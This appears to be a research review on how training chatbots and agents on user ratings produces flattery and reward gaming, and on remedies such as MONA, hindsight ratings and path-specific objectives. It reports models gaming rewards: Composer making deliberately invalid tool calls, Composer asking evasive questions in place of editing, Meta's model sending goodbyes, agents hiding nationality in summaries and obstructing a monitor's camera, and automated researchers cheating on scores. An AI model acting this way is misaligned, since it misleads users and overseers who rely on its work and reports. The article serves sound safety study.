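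OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let some users try new models before launch. It also promised to block launches over concerns such as deception or personality, even if A/B tests looked good. That rule would have changed the April decision if managers had trusted their testers' impressions over the numbers.

OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which it would need a way to measure. One of the longer-term measures it already had was whether users returned daily, and HH did well on it. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study shows that frequent use is a poor sign that a chatbot is helping someone, though not that heavy use causes harm, since lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more.

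The safety researchers on that study suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed until it was revived months later, after reports of severe harm to some users.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced its default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, which validated users less. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users and announced a "Code Orange". The accompanying memo included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, so the company still had a commercial reason to prefer a model that people returned to.

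### What Meta's heart reactions cost

Meta published far more numbers than OpenAI. Han and colleagues chose heart reactions as their signal partly because users who gave more of them tended to stay. Users who gave hearts to a share of first-day responses ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. This may be because people who like the chatbot both give hearts and come back, so a model that gets more hearts from the same people would not necessarily retain more users. The study does not report retention for the versions trained on hearts.

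To train these versions, the researchers had the model write four responses to each prompt and favoured the one with the highest score. Separate reward models scored helpfulness, safety and the chance that a user would give a heart, each on its own set of prompts. Only the weight on hearts differed between versions.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight (0.1) | Heavy weight (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
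| Hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The paper's introduction describes the 28% increase as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which doesn't fit these numbers well. Helpfulness fell by 16% in the heavily weighted version, as the paper later acknowledges. That percentage may make the loss look larger than it was, because zero on such a score has no special meaning. Differences between scores are easier to interpret, because the helpfulness model learned from pairs of responses. Under the usual formula, the heavily weighted version's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's response about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the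 figure is about 52%.

The safety results are less clear. Unsafe responses rose by about 1.4 percentage points at both the lighter and the heavier weight, but the paper gives no margin of error. Still, there was reason to expect some harm, because users seldom give hearts to refusals, even appropriate ones. As a result, the heart model sometimes scored appropriate refusals too low. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of its training data, but this made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. They also found that the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones.

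Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Together with the goodbyes, this shows that they generally tended to end conversations. In one example, a user just greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Meta had rewarded hearts, which users often leave at the end of a chat. Chai's conversations, by contrast, got longer when it rewarded replies that kept people talking.

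Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the heavily weighted version, but the share of responses containing "bye" almost tripled even at the moderate weight. The two versions seem to differ in degree. Their remedy was to try several weights and choose a moderate one. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when a response already scores well for helpfulness, but did not test this.

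### Why a good predictor can fail once a model trains on it

Han and colleagues tested their heart model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. For each version, they averaged the predicted scores over the same 10,000 prompts and compared that average with the change in hearts in a live test. The correlation was 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. They concluded that the score could be used to help decide which models to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

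None of the ten versions had trained directly on the heart score. That matters because training searches for responses that score highly, including those that the reward model overrates. The score of a response has two parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true appeal} + \text{error}$$

If scores are too high as often as they are too low, the errors nearly cancel out over 10,000 prompts. The averages can then rank ten models correctly even if individual scores are unreliable.

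Training works with single responses. Suppose each response's score is its true appeal plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 across the responses to a prompt. The highest-scoring of four responses then scores 1.46 above the mean on average, but half of that, 0.73, is error. As training repeats this choice, the model learns whatever the overrated responses have in common, such as a cheerful goodbye. The errors are then all in the same direction, so averaging over more prompts no longer removes them.

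Meta's results allow a rough check of the predictor. The average predicted score rose from 0.0221 to 0.0260 (about 18%) in the moderate version and to 0.0293 (about 33%) in the heavily weighted one. Actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The predicted direction was correct, but the predicted increases may have been too large.

The live test is too imprecise to settle this. A million prompts at a rate of 0.1% yield about 1,000 hearts. The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 1% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the other, so both predictions fall within their intervals. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one user can send many.

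Even perfectly predicting which responses get hearts would not establish what a heart indicates about a response. Before training, users mostly gave hearts to encouraging messages, pleasant endings and answers that seemed correct. Once a model has learned to get hearts, it may receive more of them by producing more encouraging messages and pleasant endings, without its answers seeming any more correct.

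### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent that can read files, run commands and change a user's code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains the agent's model, Composer, on what its users do. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, but the person supervising the model is much harder to simulate than the computer. Training on real use avoids the need to simulate that person.

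Each round of training begins with billions of tokens of interactions with the current model. Software turns users' responses into rewards, and the training algorithm uses them to adjust the model. The company then runs its own tests for major losses of ability and releases the new version if the results are good. A round takes about five hours, so the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour.

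Companies can infer feedback from what users do, without asking for ratings. In the company's A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the size of the test, its margins of error or the full reward formula.

During training, Composer learned to avoid bad rewards without doing its task. Its tool calls, such as a call to read a file, have to follow a fixed format, and the training software originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

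A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the chance of success is $p$. An honest attempt is then worth

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

on average, while a discarded example is worth 0. A broken call therefore beats an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. They are then worth −1, and an honest attempt can never be worse.

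Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" this trick and broke the calls deliberately. Training could produce the same behaviour without the model planning it. Training makes failed attempts less likely but doesn't penalise broken calls, because those examples are discarded, so the share of broken calls grows on hard tasks.

In this case, the users presumably saw the task fail, but the software discarded the evidence. This is reward hacking in the wider sense, because the loophole was in how the company processed the feedback and the users were not fooled or flattered. Training on live behaviour adds many such loopholes, because each step between the user and the reward can contain one.

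The other trick was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose anything for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Because users sometimes want such questions, Cursor could not simply penalize them as it had penalized broken calls. But the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward until the share was stable. It has not explained how the new reward separates useful questions from evasive ones.

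Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulations, because people with work to do will complain, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". Live use exposes behaviour that annoys users or changes a number the company watches, but it is worse at exposing faults that users don't see. Code with a security flaw could stay in a project for months and count as a success throughout. Users may also like the fault, as the people in OpenAI's A/B test did.

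They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is correct, but the reward did not capture what users wanted, which is why the broken calls and the questions both raised it.

Cursor expects to train on longer tasks, in which a user returns after several hours and judges the finished work. The company thinks this feedback will be less frequent but clearer. It is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or kinds of work. These could fit their users better but could also learn tricks that work only on those users.

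### What developers said in late 2026

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. The new version is organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the spec that criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should consider how a user might respond if they had more information or more time to think. But it should help the user reflect and leave the decision to them, because a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants would undermine their control.

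This rule governs the model's behaviour but does not settle which signals should train it. A company could follow the rule and still use thumbs-up ratings as one reward among several, if the other rewards were strong enough to prevent flattery. In late 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company paid attention to user return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

Meta's social chat models, as its researchers described them in 2026, still learned mainly from annotators' preferences. Cursor relies much more on user behaviour and is extending its use. The difference may partly reflect the products, since whether an edit survives in someone's code is some evidence of whether it worked, while a heart on a friendly message may show only that the message was friendly.

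### The states' allegations against OpenAI

American states have begun to argue in court that ChatGPT's agreeableness was a design choice. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The state alleges that the company built ChatGPT to act as a friend or even a romantic partner to maximize engagement and subscription revenue, Shanley reports in *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*. The complaint cites OpenAI's own statement about the April 2025 update, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication.

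Eight more states filed separate suits on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young people and would keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the incidents in the suits may all predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

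These are allegations, and they differ from OpenAI's account on whether the company intended the flattery. If it wanted an agreeable chatbot because agreement keeps people subscribed, the training worked as intended. The flattery was feedback gaming if the company wanted a helpful chatbot and training on ratings produced a flattering one instead. Internal records of the reward weights, the A/B results and the discussion before the launch would be the best evidence of what the company wanted.

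## What reduces feedback gaming, and at what cost?

A developer who trains on ratings has to decide how much later ratings count. If only the next rating counts, the system gains nothing by slowly changing a user, but training fully rewards flattery. If ratings over many months count, training can penalize flattery that people come to regret, but it also rewards the system for making people easier to please.

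Suppose a chatbot advises the same user over several visits. Frank advice earns a rating of 0.7 every time. Flattery earns 0.9 at first and 0.4 afterwards, because the user regrets having followed it. Encouraging the user to depend on the chatbot earns 0.5, then 0.6, then 0.9 at every later visit. The totals, with these invented ratings, are:

| Visits that training counts | Frank advice | Flattery | Encouraging dependence |
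|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | **0.9** | 0.5 |
| 2 | **1.4** | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | **2.1** | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.1 | **2.9** |

Frank advice wins only when the horizon is two or three visits. A developer can't count on finding that range, because it depends on how quickly people regret flattery and how quickly they become dependent, and both vary from user to user. If people became dependent before they regretted the flattery, frank advice would not win at any horizon.

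Meta trains its social chat models to improve one reply at a time, treating the earlier conversation as fixed. Even this very short horizon does not prevent flattery. Nie and colleagues found that a model trained to predict thumbs-up favoured flattering replies, because users often give thumbs-up, like hearts, at the end of a chat, when exchanging pleasantries.

### Borrowing foresight from an overseer

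*MONA*, from Google DeepMind, keeps the short horizon but gets foresight from the person or program that judges the agent. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". At each step, the agent takes the action that maximizes

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps don't count. TAMER relied on a similar idea, that a trainer who presses a key has already thought about where the move leads.

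The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three simulated settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another for passing them. Ordinary training credited the first step with the second reward, so the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor programs. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. These results held across ten training runs per method.

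In another setting, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, but the MONA model did not. For example, the ordinarily trained model made a Welsh teacher's finances sound healthy and an otherwise identical English teacher's sound precarious.

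The last setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected the block falling in, but an agent that first obstructed the camera's view could score by pushing in two blocks. Agents that planned further ahead were more likely to obstruct the camera. But when the overseer's estimates were noisy, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, so a developer would again have to find a middle range of planning horizons.

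MONA removes the incentive for tricks that need several steps, such as making a user dependent now to get better ratings later. As the researchers acknowledge, it cannot fix flattery that works within one reply. The agent also still has an incentive to make an action look wise to the overseer.

An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. The researchers' example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have rated it badly. Because of this drawback, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead. They designed MONA for much more capable systems, whose tricks people might not detect.

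### Asking for the rating afterwards

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, deal with immediate flattery by delaying the rating. RLHS stands for "Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation". A person who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. If $m$ is what the chatbot said, $d$ is what the user then decides, and $U(s,d)$ is how well the decision works out when the facts are $s$, the two kinds of rating are roughly

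$$\text{immediate} = \sum_s b(s \mid m)\,U(s,d) \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,d)$$

The chatbot's message can change the user's belief $b$ but not the true probabilities $P$. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and no model in the shop has it. The chatbot says that one does, and the shopper is 90% convinced and buys it. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the shopper expects the purchase to be worth 0.8, but it is actually worth −1. If the chatbot answers honestly, the shopper buys nothing, which is worth 0 both at the time and in hindsight. The lie therefore earns a higher rating than the honest answer if the shopper rates the chatbot immediately, but a lower one if the shopper rates it in hindsight.

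Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could hurt people, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the user, the decision and the outcome. They trained small Llama models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and university courses, with 10,000 comparisons for each task. When training used immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose while the true value of the users' decisions fell, becoming negative in the shopping task. Both rose with hindsight ratings.

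They then tested the shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned a chatbot about three products, and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. The true value was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on its price.

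| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before participants knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that chose between them by thumbs-up ratings in an A/B test could easily have picked the one that most buyers regretted using.

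The study suits the method well because a single fact determined whether each purchase was a mistake. Advice about a career or a marriage has no such test, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of cause and effect. The method also reduced general sycophancy only slightly. On a separate benchmark where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the one trained in hindsight 0.667.

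Ratings given in hindsight can also miss a chatbot's influence on what people want. If a chatbot turns a user into a conspiracy theorist and the user is happy with the change, they will rate it highly afterwards. The shopping study could not test this, because the researchers gave each participant a fixed requirement.

MONA's developers have another objection. In the loan setting, they replaced the overseer's judgment with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The agent again hid the nationality in its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to their tone. The developers therefore rank ways of judging an action by how much each relies on outcomes. They consider it safest to ask whether the overseer could complete the task after the action, and they rank simulated outcomes near the bottom, just above real ones.

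The disagreement is mostly about which failure a developer has more reason to fear. Present-day chatbots that win approval with false reassurance do so in a single reply, and there is better evidence that hindsight ratings reduce this than that MONA does. MONA's restrictions would make more sense for an agent that could find a plan with good visible results and hidden harm, because hindsight ratings would reward that plan.

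### Giving no credit for a changed user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let a system plan ahead but calculate its reward as if it had no effect on the user. They call something like a person's political beliefs a "delicate" state, because designers can't easily say which beliefs a system should aim for and a system that tried to change them could do harm. If $Z_a$ stands for the user's beliefs and tastes after the system takes action $a$, ordinary training maximizes $U(a, Z_a)$. Their method maximizes

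$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is what those beliefs and tastes would have been after some default action $\bar a$.

In the earlier simulated news feed, polarizing a left-wing user with seven right-wing posts raised the expected number of clicks from 12 to about 18. If the score is calculated as if the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts stayed at 40%, the same strategy scores only 0.7 + 23 × 0.4 = 9.9 clicks, so the system scores higher by leaving the user's opinions alone.

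A system trained this way can still respond to changes it didn't try to cause. In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent calculates the short path's value as if the person were still standing there, so it goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

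Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where an outer loop copies the most accurate recommenders. They changed only the outer loop's score, calculating it with either the readers' original tastes or an estimate of how those tastes would have developed anyway. Readers' tastes drifted more slowly, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, which moves recommenders between groups of readers, eventually led to more drift because it made the recommenders more accurate.

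Drift slowed but did not stop, because the simulated readers grew fonder of whatever they saw, even when a program chose articles at random. A system with no incentive to change people is safe only if its side effects on them are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this assumption "stability", and they know of no general way to prove it.

The method also requires designers to decide which parts of a person are delicate, choose a default, and estimate how the person would have changed under it. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the required effect without further assumptions, because nobody can observe the same user both with and without the recommendations. Carroll and colleagues' penalty for shifting tastes requires similar estimates, but it rewards a recommender for keeping people close to a baseline, whereas a path-specific score gives it no incentive to change or preserve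 their tastes.

### Safety data and filters

A simpler approach is to keep training on ratings but also train the model to avoid the worst behaviors that earn high ratings. Williams and colleagues tried this with the chatbots that had learned to exploit simulated users.

They first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the chatbots behaved almost as harmfully in the therapy setting as before. However, their scores on tests of sycophancy and toxic language improved, so a developer who checked only those scores would have thought the remedy worked. The safety examples apparently taught the chatbots to behave well on questions like those in the tests, while harmful replies still earned high ratings in the therapy conversations.

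The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four designs: a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no design was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge was less likely to flag this, and users would also be less likely to notice it than a missing ticket.

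The filter failed in two ways. For bookings and advice on risky acts, the judge missed much of the bad behaviour. For therapy and politics, it caught most of it, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that passed. A filter removes examples without changing the ratings, so training still favours whatever earns the highest rating in the remaining conversations.

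### Correcting the reward model

Developers can also change the score itself. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose lowers the reward for agreeing with a false belief by just enough to stop training from making agreement more common. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$, the factor by which RLHF favours a response with reward $r$, over responses that agree with the user, and $m_0$ its average over those that correct them. For a single prompt, the smallest sufficient penalty on agreement is

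$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

if $m_1$ is larger, and zero otherwise, where $\beta$ is the strength of optimization. In the earlier example, where agreement was worth 0.24 more than correction and strong optimization raised it from 20% to 74%, a penalty of 0.24 keeps it at 20%, and the reward model's other preferences still count.

To apply the penalty, a developer needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs, because penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so any sycophancy from earlier training remains. To prevent that earlier sycophancy, Yang and colleagues recommend starting with the choice of training data.

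In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin and Fox (2026) split the reward into five parts: resisting pressure, using the information provided, keeping a consistent position, avoiding undue agreement and getting the facts right. They argue that a single score doesn't distinguish a model that gives in to the user from one that ignores the evidence. Their training reduced sycophancy on every measure they used across five base models. It also reduced the effect of a suggested answer by up to 17 points on a test with forms of pressure absent from training.

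A written rule against sycophancy may not be enough to prevent it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named features of a response. The researchers fitted the weights to choices that Google's Gemma model had made under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, but sycophancy still received a positive weight. A developer can see this in the weights and refit the model so that undesirable features can't receive positive ones, though this works only for features that someone has named.

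Several other corrections have had easier tests. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports success against a bias that its researchers planted by adding "Yes, you are right" to the start of many training responses. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) also used partly artificial data that linked flattery to correct answers. Flattery in real conversations has no fixed wording, so these results may not carry over. All five reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026) still showed a statistically significant preference for agreeing with the user, although it was much weaker in the four newer models than in the oldest.

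A model can also pick up a habit that has no effect on its reward. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text given to their reward model, yet the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. If flattery spreads in the same way, developers will need to clean up the conversations they train on as well as the reward.

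### Automated researchers and a model's own answers

AI systems can now search for such remedies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten problems in small open models, including sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B. For up to 48 hours, the agents read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour per attempt and tried to improve on the results.

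Almost all (98%) of the methods the agents proposed for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In one method from their shared notes, the model answers a question under pressure from a user, and training moves that answer toward the one a frozen copy of the original model gives without the pressure. This needs neither human ratings nor a stronger model to imitate, but it can't correct mistakes the model makes without pressure.

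The best method reduced sycophancy in tests the agents worked on, in a test they never saw, and in conversations an automated auditor invented. It also worked on a larger model. In separate runs that measured which parts of the setup mattered, the complete setup closed only 23% to 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

The agents' methods may have weakened instruction following. Scores for it fell on all ten problems in the main runs, by up to 12 points, although no single drop was statistically clear. The check for lost abilities could not have detected losses smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning, so later training on user ratings might undo them.

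The automated researchers sometimes gamed their own feedback. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent planned to disguise training data that copied the pattern of a sycophancy test. None of these attempts became a reported result.

### Limiting what user signals can do

Companies can keep user signals but limit their influence. Meta did this by testing different weights on heart reactions. Nie and colleagues went further, excluding predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation from reinforcement learning and using them only to help rank candidate replies, the best of which became training examples.

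They had found several faults in these predictions besides the flattery at the end of chats. Users often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer instead of giving it to a clarifying question, so the predictions were higher for long answers than for useful questions. The predictions also reflected the user's mood earlier in the conversation and the type of chat, such as romantic role-play, instead of the quality of the reply.

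Training can push too hard even on annotators' preferences, as it did with the twelfth version of Meta's model. A reward model for user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one for internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement depth fell by about 3%. Meta then decided to keep the first of these win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again.

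One failed version is weak evidence for an exact limit, and Meta judged success by engagement. A limit of this kind stops a model from exploiting errors in the reward model, but it doesn't help if people really do engage more with replies that are bad for them. It also slows any improvement from users' feedback.

### Hiding who the user is

A model can't single out gameable users if it has no way to recognize them. A company could therefore withhold stored user profiles from the model to give users some of the protection that paid annotators have.

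The evidence supports this only in part. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement, but personal conversations without a profile also raised it, by a smaller amount. The benefit would also vary between models, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* found no such increase for GPT 5.1. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to target gameable users even when they were not told that those users were gullible, so removing only the obvious labels from a profile would not be enough.

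Another option is to hide the user's traits from the reward model but not the chatbot, so that the reward model predicts what people in general think of an answer. With the ratings invented earlier for a population in which 2% of users are gameable, it would score sound advice at about 0.79 and validation at 0.21, so training would favor sound advice for every user. None of these studies tested this idea. Users' messages also reveal their traits, so the reward model would have to ignore part of the conversation, and the chatbot would learn less about harmless differences in taste. Hiding traits would also do nothing about weaknesses that all users share.

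### Checks before launch

A launch check can stop a company from releasing a flattering model just because users like it. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy after it withdrew its GPT-4o update, but in simulations by Williams and colleagues, standard tests missed the targeted harm.

Useful checks would therefore include conversations like those in training, with and without signs that a user is vulnerable. People would also need to read some of the replies, because an automated judge can miss subtler steering.

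A check also becomes less useful once developers train toward it. Chen and colleagues found that improvements from working on a single test did not generalize, so they used several tests and kept one that the agents never saw. A company could do the same with its launch tests. Acting on the results is harder, since it can mean delaying a model that users prefer to the current one.

### The remedies compared

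Because each remedy leaves some routes to a higher rating open, a developer would need to combine several.

| Remedy | Route it blocks | Evidence | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Changing users now for better ratings later | Less drift in simulated recommenders | Still rewards instant flattery and ignores regret |
| *MONA* | Tricks that need several steps | Prevented them in three simulated settings | Loses good strategies the overseer can't foresee; the overseer can still be fooled |
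| Hindsight ratings (Liang and colleagues) | False reassurance that users later discover | Regret of 23% instead of 64% in a study of 200 people | Needs realistic simulations; misses changes in what users want |
| Path-specific objectives (Farquhar and colleagues) | Reward gained through changed tastes | Slower drift in one simulated recommender | Needs an estimate of how users would have changed anyway; side effects remain |
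| Safety data | Openly harmful replies | Little effect in the therapy simulation, even at 75% of the data | Better test scores can hide the harm |
| Filtering by a judge model | Harm that the judge recognizes | Helped in some simulated settings | Can leave subtler steering |
| Corrected reward models | Reward for agreement as such | Up to 17 points less influence from suggested answers (Mohsin and Fox) | Must tell false beliefs from true ones; habits from earlier training remain |
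| Training on the model's own unpressured answers | Giving way to the user | Closed about a quarter of the gap in a small model (Chen and colleagues) | May weaken instruction-following; may not survive later training |
| Limits on user signals | Errors in predicted ratings | Engagement recovered after one failed version at Meta (Nie and colleagues) | Slower gains; no protection if users like what harms them |
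| Withholding user traits | Singling out gameable users | Matching profiles raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points | Less personalization; messages still reveal traits |
| Launch checks | Choosing a version because its flattery is popular | Standard tests missed targeted harm (Williams and colleagues) | Needs private training conversations, and a willingness to delay popular models |
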